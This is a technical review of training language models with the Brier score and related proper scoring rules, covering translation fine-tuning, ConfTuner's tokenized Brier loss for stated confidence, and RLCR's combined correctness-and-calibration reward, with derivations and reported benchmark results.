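Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with log loss, the Brier score or the spherical score, a third strictly proper rule that divides the probability of the observed token by the length of the whole probability vector, √Σpⱼ². The models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. Those trained with the Brier score learned most slowly and gave the worst results.

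They then switched scoring rules partway through training, starting from models already trained with log loss and keeping the total number of training steps unchanged. For larger models, they started from Meta's pretrained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B and changed only the loss for instruction tuning on 52,000 examples. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human reference translations (higher is better). The LLaMA rows are averages over four translation directions.

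| Model | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English–German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Transformer, English–French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

The gains are small for the translation models and more than three points for LLaMA-7B. On a test of general conversation, models tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, while models tuned with log loss did better on writing, role-play and science questions. These results measure text quality and don't show whether the models became better at judging when they were right.

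When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the English–German model with the Brier score, its Brier score and BLEU on the test set improved, but its log score worsened significantly. Two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even though they have the same optimum.

Because the Brier score is bounded, it also caused trouble with label smoothing, a common way to discourage extreme probabilities. With a smoothing factor ε and m possible tokens, label smoothing changes the target from the true distribution q to (1 − ε)q + ε/m. Shao and colleagues generalise this to any score by giving weight 1 − ε to the score for the observed token and spreading the remaining ε evenly over the scores for all tokens. If the original score is strictly proper, the expected smoothed score is best only when the model predicts the smoothed target.

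Ignoring label smoothing may lower a model's expected Brier score only slightly. Suppose there are 100 possible tokens, ε = 0.1, and the next token is certain. On a scale where higher is better, a model that reports the smoothed target has an expected Brier score of 0.812, and one that reports certainty gets 0.802. Under the log score, the second model gets minus infinity. Shao and colleagues therefore added a logarithmic penalty for any token whose probability falls below ε/m, which does not change the optimum. On ten smaller translation tasks, a model trained with ordinary label smoothing averaged 33.9 BLEU. Fine-tuning with the plain Brier score lowered this to 33.6, the smoothed version reached 33.8, and the version with the extra penalty reached 34.5.

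### Two gradients

Training with the Brier score probably starts slowly because of the score's gradient, which determines how strongly each example changes the network. The network produces a raw output zₖ, called a logit, for each token k and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). As zₖ increases, pₖ rises at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) and every other pⱼ falls at the rate pⱼpₖ.

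Let i be the token that occurred. For log loss, −ln pᵢ, the derivatives are

- −(1 − pᵢ) for the observed token's logit
- pₖ for any other logit

The Brier loss at one position is B = 1 − 2pᵢ + S, where S = Σpⱼ². Its derivatives are

- −2pᵢ(1 − 2pᵢ + S) = −2pᵢB for the observed token's logit
- 2pₖ(pₖ + pᵢ − S) for any other logit

Under log loss, the gradient on the observed token's logit is largest when the model gave that token almost no probability. Under the Brier score, this gradient contains the factor pᵢ, the probability the model gave the observed token, so it nearly vanishes in the same situation, however large the loss is. The table gives the size of the gradient when the remaining probability is spread thinly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

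| Probability of the observed token | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The first row describes an untrained network that assigns every token the same probability. The Brier gradient on the observed token's logit is about 25,000 times smaller than the log-loss gradient, and the Brier gradients on the other logits are smaller still. Later in training, the Brier gradient can be sizeable but barely raise the observed token's probability. If a model puts 0.6 and 0.4 on two wrong tokens and almost nothing on the right one, the Brier loss mostly pushes the two wrong probabilities towards each other.

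Both losses are still proper, since their expected gradients are zero at the true probabilities, but they differ in how quickly training reaches those probabilities. Shao and colleagues suggest that log loss benefits from its larger gradients early in training. They also say that they borrowed their training settings from work that used log loss, and those settings may well matter. Researchers usually train such models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. Adam can compensate for a gradient that is small everywhere, but it can't restore the emphasis that the Brier score fails to place on tokens to which the model gives almost no probability.

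The same property might be an advantage after pretraining. A typo or a bad translation in the data produces a nearly maximal gradient under log loss but almost none under the Brier score, which gives more weight to tokens that already have a reasonable probability. Shao and colleagues conjecture instead that switching scores helps a model escape a region where training had stalled. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

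### A similar result in another kind of model

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applies the Brier score to models that don't write from left to right. A continuous language flow starts with random noise at every position and gradually turns it into vectors that represent tokens. At each stage, the model predicts a probability for every token and averages the token vectors, using those probabilities as weights. Training usually either compares this average with the correct vector or applies log loss to the probabilities. Very different probabilities can produce the same average, and comparing vectors can't distinguish between them, whereas the Brier loss scores the probabilities directly.

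Jiang and colleagues started all their models from the same pretrained checkpoints and trained them further on about 614 million tokens. They used GPT-2 large, an older language model, to measure how predictable the generated text was. The Brier version scored 34.9 (lower is better) on a corpus of web text, compared with 43.7 for the vector comparison and 53.6 for log loss with the same frozen token vectors. On a second corpus, the scores were 80.1, 83.6 and 89.9, respectively.

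The ranking changed when they estimated the probability each model gave to unseen real text. In their main version of that test, log loss beat the Brier score on both corpora, 38.4 to 41.6 and 46.4 to 55.5 (lower is better). This resembles the earlier translation result, in which, after pretraining, the Brier score improved the generated text but log loss remained better at the quantity it directly optimises. A second version of the test, which treats one of the model's inputs as fixed, put the Brier model slightly ahead on web text, so the comparison also depends on how one estimates the probability of a text in these models.

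## A Brier loss on the confidence token: ConfTuner

Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to train a model to write a confidence such as "80%", because the Brier score has no gradient through the choice of a token. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by computing the Brier score for every confidence the model could have written and weighting each score by the model's probability of writing that confidence.

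### Training on substitute labels

Earlier researchers usually trained the model to copy target confidence figures. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) sorted arithmetic questions into types, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and fine-tuned it to write that accuracy as a percentage after its answer. Every question of a type had the same label, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could be labeled low-confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

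The training questions were all additions and subtractions. On a test set of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the fine-tuned model had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant forecast chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, the model did no better than the constant, scoring 0.155 against 0.153. The model also seemed to write only confidence figures that had appeared in its training labels. Lin and colleagues called their approach less principled than reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, and said they chose it partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

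Later methods refined the confidence labels: SaySelf derives them from the consistency of many sampled responses, and LACIE from another model's judgement of how confident a response sounds. But a model that reproduces its labels perfectly is only as well calibrated as the labels are. A proper score doesn't need confidence labels, only a grade of 1 or 0 for whether each answer is correct. Individual grades are noisy, but their average over similar answers is the probability of being correct, and reporting that probability minimizes the expected loss.

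### From a written figure to a loss

ConfTuner prompts the model to answer in one or two sentences and then write "Confidence:" and a percentage. Training on each question takes four steps.

1. The model writes its answer and a grader marks it, giving y = 1 or y = 0. For the training questions the grader is GPT-4o.
2. At the position where the figure belongs, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner keeps only the logits for the tokens 0, 1, …, N, where N is 100 for percentages.
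3. A softmax over these logits gives probabilities q₀, …, q_N that add up to 1.
4. The loss is the average squared error of the possible figures, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score:

ℓ(q, y) = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "100" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1. The squared errors are 1 and 0.25, so the loss is 0.925. No sampling of the figure is involved, and calculus gives the derivative for each token's logit as

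qₖ (eₖ − ℓ), where eₖ = (y − k/N)²

Training raises the logits of figures with below-average error and lowers the others. In the example, the derivatives are +0.0675 for "100" and −0.0675 for "50". If the model had given "100" a probability of 0.999 and "50" a probability of 0.001, the derivatives would be about ninety times smaller because of the factor qₖ. A model that almost always writes "100" therefore learns slowly from confident mistakes, much as a model trained with the Brier score on ordinary text learns slowly about improbable tokens.

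The loss does not include the model's probability of generating the answer, so it gives the model no incentive to replace a doubtful answer with an obviously wrong one that it could safely rate at 0%. Training can still change later answers by accident, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence. Li and colleagues limit these changes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

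### Why the best output is the nearest figure

Let η be the correctness probability. If the model writes figure i, its expected squared error is

η(1 − i/N)² + (1 − η)(i/N)² = (η − i/N)² + η(1 − η)

This is the calculation for the ordinary Brier score with i/N in place of the report. Averaging over the figures, with weights that add up to 1, gives the expected loss:

η(1 − η) + Σᵢ qᵢ (η − i/N)²

The first term does not depend on the model's figures. The second is a weighted average of squared distances, and a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest item. The sum is therefore smallest when all the probability is on the figure closest to η, which is Li and colleagues' theorem. If η is exactly halfway between the two closest figures, any split of the probability between them gives the same minimum.

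Take η = 0.667 and a scale that runs from 0% to 100% in ten steps. The constant term is 0.2221, and the nearest figures have these expected losses:

| Figure written | Squared distance from η | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0279 | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 0.0045 | 0.2266 |
| 70% | 0.0011 | 0.2232 |
| 80% | 0.0177 | 0.2398 |
| 100% | 0.1109 | 0.3330 |

A model could also write 60% a third of the time and 70% two thirds of the time. Its figures would average 66.7%, but its expected loss would be 0.2243, higher than if it always wrote 70%. Rounding itself adds little to the expected loss, at most 0.000025 on a scale of 0 to 100 and at most 0.003 on a scale of 0 to 9.

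ConfTuner's loss is linear in the token probabilities, so it is proper in a different sense from log loss on the next token. With log loss, the token probabilities are themselves the forecast. ConfTuner's forecast is instead the confidence figure the model writes, and the loss is lowest when the model puts probability 1 on the best figure and 0 on all the others. A perfectly trained model would write "70" with probability 1 when its answer had a 70% chance of being right.

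### Squaring the average confidence instead

Applying the Brier score to the model's average confidence, m = Σ qᵢ · i/N, would not push the model to concentrate its probability on the correct confidence token. The expected loss would be (η − m)² + η(1 − η), which is lowest for every distribution whose average is η. With η = 0.667, a model could come close to the lowest loss by putting all its probability on "67", or by putting about two thirds on "100" and one third on "0". The second model would write only 100% or 0%, and if the software always picked the most probable token, it would write 100% every time.

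The two losses differ by the variance of the figures:

Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)² = (y − m)² + Σᵢ qᵢ (i/N − m)²

ConfTuner's loss therefore combines the squared error of the average confidence with a penalty for spreading probability over different confidence levels. For the mixture of 100% and 0%, the penalty is 0.222, which doubles the expected loss to 0.444.

The same issue arises when researchers train models to write numbers accurately. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a loss that squares the error of the expected number. This loss has more than one minimum, which the paper mentions as a reason to use the expected absolute difference instead. The expected absolute difference works when the right number is known. For confidence, the only target is a grade of 0 or 1, and the expected absolute difference becomes the absolute error, which would push the model towards 0% or 100%.

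Squaring the average is a reasonable choice if software reads m directly from the network and shows it to the user. The number can then take any value between 0 and 1. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues for differentiable readouts of this kind, partly because written confidences tend to take only a few values.

### When the options carry the probabilities

In multiple choice, each option has a probability, so the forecast is already numeric. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) design small models for decisions such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court communication. They train the option probabilities directly with the sum of log loss and the Brier score.

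They also explain how sampling can lead to the same place. Suppose the model samples option a with probability pₐ and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option was right and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln pₐ. Since pₐ∇ln pₐ = ∇pₐ, the average update is

Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

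This is half the gradient of the Brier score, with the sign that makes the update lower the score. If an option is right 70% of the time and the model gives it 50%, the average reward for sampling it is 0.2, so training raises its probability. When the model gives it 70%, the average reward is zero. The identity holds only if we treat pₐ in the reward as a constant when differentiating.

Antunes and colleagues prefer the direct score when the right option is known, because it has the same optimum without the sampling noise. The sampled reward is useful when only the chosen option gets a grade. For example, sending a document to the wrong office shows that the choice was wrong, but not which office would have been right.

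With a reward of just cₐ, the expected reward is linear in the option probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely option. The model then chooses well, but its probabilities are no longer usable as forecasts. ConfTuner's loss is also linear, in the probabilities of the confidence tokens, and it corresponds to sampling a token k and receiving a reward of −(y − k/N)². Linearity does no harm here because each token stands for a probability, so putting all the weight on one token means settling on one forecast.

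Computing the whole sum also avoids an exploration problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in standard reinforcement learning on stated confidence, the model keeps most of its probability on a few confidence values, so training samples few distinct values per question. ConfTuner's gradient includes every value at each step, although the probabilities of unlikely values still change slowly.

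Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, use a two-option version. They add a "confident" token and an "unconfident" token to the vocabulary, then fine-tune the model to write "confident" after its right answers and "unconfident" after its wrong ones. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. Ordinary log loss is strictly proper here because the token probability is itself the forecast that the answer is correct.

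Their recipe also allows dropping some of the wrong answers from the training data, which changes the probability the model learns from log loss. If training keeps a share α of the wrong answers, the best score for an answer with correctness probability p becomes p/(p + α(1 − p)). For example, keeping half of them raises the best score for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct to 67%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so this does no harm when the score is only used to decide which questions go to a larger model, as in their experiments.

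### Results on three models

Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from Wikipedia. ConfTuner needed only about 2,000 questions, with one graded response to each, and training took 4 minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf used 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions and took 120 minutes. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training: TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA.

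| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE, five datasets | Average AUROC, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

ConfTuner did better on both averages than SaySelf, LACIE and a method that asks the model three times and averages its confidence figures. The averages include HotpotQA, though. On the other four datasets, Llama's mean ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125.

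The fall in ECE on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because the original Llama was badly overconfident and got 36% of the answers right, so writing 36% after every answer would have brought its ECE close to zero. AUROC on the same questions, which a constant figure can't improve, rose from 0.688 to 0.738. Li and colleagues report ECE and AUROC but not the Brier score, which would have reflected both kinds of improvement.

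Qwen's result is harder to reconcile with the theorem. After training, it still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA, where it answered 29% of questions correctly. Reporting about 30% confidence on every question would have been far better calibrated. Poor transfer can't be the reason, because the training questions came from the same dataset. Training evidently stopped far from the optimum, perhaps because Qwen started with nearly all its probability on the highest confidence score, where the gradient is tiny. Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Ministral on a scale of 0 to 9 and only Llama on percentages, but the coarser scale is an unlikely explanation because Ministral improved greatly. Ministral's learning rate, however, was three times Qwen's.

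Transfer was uneven for all three models. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K stayed at 0.13. Llama's ECE on StrategyQA fell only from 0.147 to 0.139, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.515 after training, barely better than chance. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its ECE on mathematics fell to 0.075, compared with 0.128 after training on HotpotQA, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231. As with the extra output that Kadavath and colleagues trained, training with a proper score on one kind of question does not guarantee calibration on another.

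### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues compared several other ways to get a confidence from Llama. One was a separate single-layer classifier that reads the network's last hidden state (the vector from which it computes the next token) while the rest of the network stays fixed. Another, used earlier by Kadavath's team, was the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is right. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

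| Source of Llama's confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's figure | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.669 | 0.343 |
| Classifier, random starting weights | 0.634 | 0.200 |
| Classifier, starting from the model's own weights | 0.656 | 0.131 |
| ConfTuner, figure before the answer | 0.643 | 0.177 |
| ConfTuner, figure after the answer | 0.674 | 0.108 |

Without any training, the probability of "True" ranked answers almost as well as ConfTuner, and it did clearly better on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.775 against 0.682). Its ECE was much worse, but a simple remapping of its probabilities, fitted to some graded answers, might have fixed much of that. The comparison is therefore better evidence about ranking than about how well the method could be calibrated.

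The better of the two classifiers came close to ConfTuner, which suggests that the original network already contained most of the useful information about correctness, but its written confidence rarely reflected it. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to training the whole network, which can learn to carry more of this information into the last hidden state. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a larger advantage for such classifiers over written confidence. In both model families it covers, a classifier on the hidden states had almost no reliability error and better resolution, while the written confidence was systematically too high.

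Confidence was less accurate when the model wrote it before the answer than after. This makes sense because the model can't yet use the answer itself, so its confidence has to cover every answer it might write.

Training the models to state their confidence also changed their accuracy. Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, while Ministral's rose from 37.8% to 43.2% on TruthfulQA. For Llama, Li and colleagues had to add ordinary next-token loss to the Brier loss. Without it, the model sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.072 instead of 0.041. Adding the same loss worsened Ministral's ECE from 0.103 to 0.180, so they left it out for that model.

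### Words, other models' answers and practical uses

The loss trains only numerical confidence, but people often express confidence in words. Li and colleagues therefore asked the trained models to rate their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". The trained Llama's average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. They also asked Llama to express its uncertainty freely, in phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", and had GPT-4o convert each response into a percentage. The trained model's average ECE was 0.148, against 0.191 for the original, and its AUROC was 0.682, against 0.624. On StrategyQA, however, the original model's phrases were better calibrated. The ECE also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the phrases, which may differ from how a human reader would.

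In another experiment, Llama was trained to give a confidence score for answers written by GPT-4o. Its scores had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own scores. Asking GPT-4o three times and averaging its scores gave a better AUROC than Llama's, 0.641, but a worse ECE, 0.150, and costs more. A developer without access to a model's parameters could train a small model to supply the confidence scores.

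Li and colleagues also tested two uses of the confidence scores. In self-correction, a model revises any answer to which it gave less than 50% confidence. This raised the trained Qwen's accuracy from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while the original Qwen lost about half a point or less on each. The gains were small, and Qwen was the worst calibrated of the three trained models. In a cascade, a cheaper model sends its least confident answers to a stronger one to correct. With the same number of answers sent to GPT-4o, using the trained Llama's scores instead of the original's raised accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA. This result depends only on the order of the scores, because the system always sends the answers with the lowest ones.

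In safety and hallucination detection, a developer may want a threshold that flags only a very small share of harmless cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that stated confidence came in steps too coarse for this and that token probabilities worked better. ConfTuner allows 101 confidence values, but nothing in its loss makes a model use more than a few of them.

The method also requires that the confidence figure appear in a known position and that the answer before it receive a single grade. Li and colleagues list longer conversations and more varied expressions of confidence as open problems.

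### The measurement depends on the prompt

Comparisons between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are less stable than tables of results suggest. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, giving 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the probability of the answer's tokens. One version used the bare question, and another used the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

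With the bare question, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for the stated confidence. With the original prompt, the token probabilities reached 0.757. The ECE gap between the two signals changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size of 0.304 under the bare question. Under each metric, which signal was better changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction.

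Kim and Kang did not test ConfTuner, and they measured the probability of the answer's tokens, not the probability of "True". But on Llama, the gap between ConfTuner (0.674) and the probability of "True" (0.669) is much smaller than the shifts they found, so another prompt could plausibly reverse the ranking. When they had models judge answers the models had not written, stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. ConfTuner's AUROC of 0.628 on GPT-4o's answers suggests that such judgements remain difficult even after training on graded examples.

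## Rewarding a right answer and an honest confidence together: RLCR

ConfTuner trains only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the answers too, but the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) adds the Brier score to this reward so that a single training run can improve both the answers and the confidence.

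### How a correctness-only reward breeds overconfidence

With a correctness-only reward, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the responses that the grader marks right, so it is highest when that total is 1. Training therefore keeps pushing token probabilities on the training questions towards certainty, even where the model began by guessing. If two of eight sampled responses reach the right answer, GRPO makes both more likely, even if one reached it by sound reasoning and the other by luck.

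Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. On AIME24, a set of thirty problems from an American mathematics contest, GRPO raised the model's mean confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper defines this confidence as the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities, rather than a confidence the model states. A product this high is implausible for long responses, so the figures are probably averaged over response length.

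Over five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of this signal fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. However, in the bins where the model was overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Stated confidence has the same problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone and only afterwards asked it how sure it was. It reported between 85% and 100% confidence for practically every answer. When asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, it gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR version also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence.

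### The reward and its two guarantees

Let y be 1 if the grader marks the answer right and 0 if not, and let q be the stated confidence. The RLCR reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 1.20 |
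| 100% | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. Suppose the model has settled on an answer whose correctness probability is p. The expected value of y is p, and the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q = p. Honest reporting therefore maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. That reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

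A model may have to choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it reports the probability honestly in each case, the first answer earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, and the second earns 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09.

The second guarantee depends on the correctness term, because the Brier loss on its own can favour an answer that is less likely to be right. With honest confidence, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 for an answer with a 10% chance of being right and 0.21 for one with a 30% chance, because the second outcome is harder to predict. Moving from 10% to 30% therefore raises the expected loss by 0.12, but it also raises the expected reward for correctness by 0.20. In general, if p is the chance of being right, the expected Brier loss p(1 − p) grows at the rate 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, while the expected reward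 for correctness grows at the rate 1. Log loss can't simply replace the Brier term, because its expected value grows at an unlimited rate near p = 0 and can outweigh any fixed reward for correctness.

Both guarantees concern the best response a model could give with the information it has. They don't say whether training will find it.

### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third and removed both in the rest, adding irrelevant paragraphs so that every question came with eight. The training data therefore included many questions on which the model should be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and finally a confidence.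 A separate reward encouraged it to keep to this format. GRPO sampled 32 responses per question and applied the RLCR reward to each whole response.

The grader accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. For a question about the actor Jacques Sernas, the reference nationality was "Lithuanian-born French", so "French" would be marked wrong. The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. With any grader, the reward trains the model to report the probability that the grader will accept its answer.

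For comparison, the researchers paired the model trained on correctness alone with several other sources of confidence. Two of these were classifiers, each a separate copy of the seven-billion-parameter base model, trained to read a question and response and predict whether the answer was right. One was trained with log loss and the other with the Brier score. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, and averages over six other datasets.

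| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, others | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| + Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

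RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA is 0.9 points lower than correctness-only training's, well within the margin of error of about three points on each figure. The correctness-only model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would for a model that always reports 100% confidence.

A model that wrote 62% after every answer would have an even lower ECE than RLCR's 0.03, so that result is less impressive than it seems. But that model's Brier score would be 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21, so RLCR's confidence figures carry information about individual answers. They are more informative on held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as in training, where the AUROC was 0.80.

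On the six other datasets, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, almost the same as the 0.23 it would have had if it had written 50% after every answer. On SimpleQA, a collection of questions about obscure facts, it answered 12% correctly and had an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, where it answered 91% correctly, its ECE of 0.30 can only come from too little confidence. (The correctness-only model's ECE there was 0.09, because it was usually almost certain and the dataset was easy.) The RLCR model seems to have learned a level of hedging that suited HotpotQA and applied it to datasets where it didn't fit. Its AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence of transfer, since hedging alone can't raise AUROC.

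The classifiers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and fell behind elsewhere. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: RLCR has the model write an analysis, it uses one network for both answering and judging, and its confidence has to adjust as the model's accuracy changes during training. Their experiments examine only the analysis.

Results on other models vary. With OLMo-2-7B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, the drop was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23, and RLCR's Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the model would have got by reporting the same well-chosen confidence for every answer. For both models, accuracy was within a point of correctness-only training.

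### Mathematics and a misleading loss of accuracy

In a second set of runs, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Averaged over three mathematics tests, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for training on correctness alone, and reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR but separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

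The RLCR model's analyses of its math solutions rarely mentioned specific steps. The researchers therefore added a short supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 critique the base model's solutions to 500 problems, then fine-tuned the base model on the solutions and critiques. After RLCR training, this version matched the classifiers' AUROC and had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on non-mathematical questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

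Most of this drop in accuracy came from a formatting habit rather than forgetting. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put numbers there when the question had nothing to do with mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%. The ECE on these questions also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21, so part of the warmed-up model's apparent advantage in calibration disappeared with the new prompt.

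### Does the written analysis help?

Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis. Its responses on HotpotQA shrank from 249 tokens to 113, accuracy stayed about the same, and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from the reward, not the prompt.

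The researchers removed the analysis only at test time, from a model trained to write one, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if it never learned to write one. They also trained some classifiers on RLCR responses with the confidence figures deleted, and others on responses from a model rewarded only for correctness. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained on RLCR text did better, but at 7 billion the two groups did about equally well. The analysis seems to spell out reasons for doubt that a large enough network can detect in the solution itself.

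### Confidence in rival answers

When only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the different answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1, but by less than the totals of the model trained only for correctness.

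RLCR's reward scores each response separately and never compares the confidence in one answer with that in another. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore give two incompatible answers confidences that add up to more than 100%. For example, a model might give its usual answer to each of a set of questions 90% of the time and a rare answer the other 10%. The usual answers are right 90% of the time, and the rare ones 10%. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of answer, the correct confidence is 82% for both (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 164%. To do better, the model would need information about the other answers it might have given.

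When the researchers sampled several responses and weighted each one's vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote or with the single most confident response. Averaging the confidence over several analyses of the same answer slightly improved the Brier score.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

The main objection to RLCR comes from Ma and colleagues, who argue that a combined reward sets the two goals against each other during training. Their proof considers an overconfident model that has somewhat more confidence in its right responses than in its wrong ones. To improve accuracy, training has to shift probability from wrong responses to right ones, and this raises the average confidence. To reduce overconfidence, the average has to fall. The gradients for the two goals therefore point in partly opposite directions. (Ma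 and colleagues compare them using the Fisher metric, which measures an update by how much it changes the model's output probabilities.)

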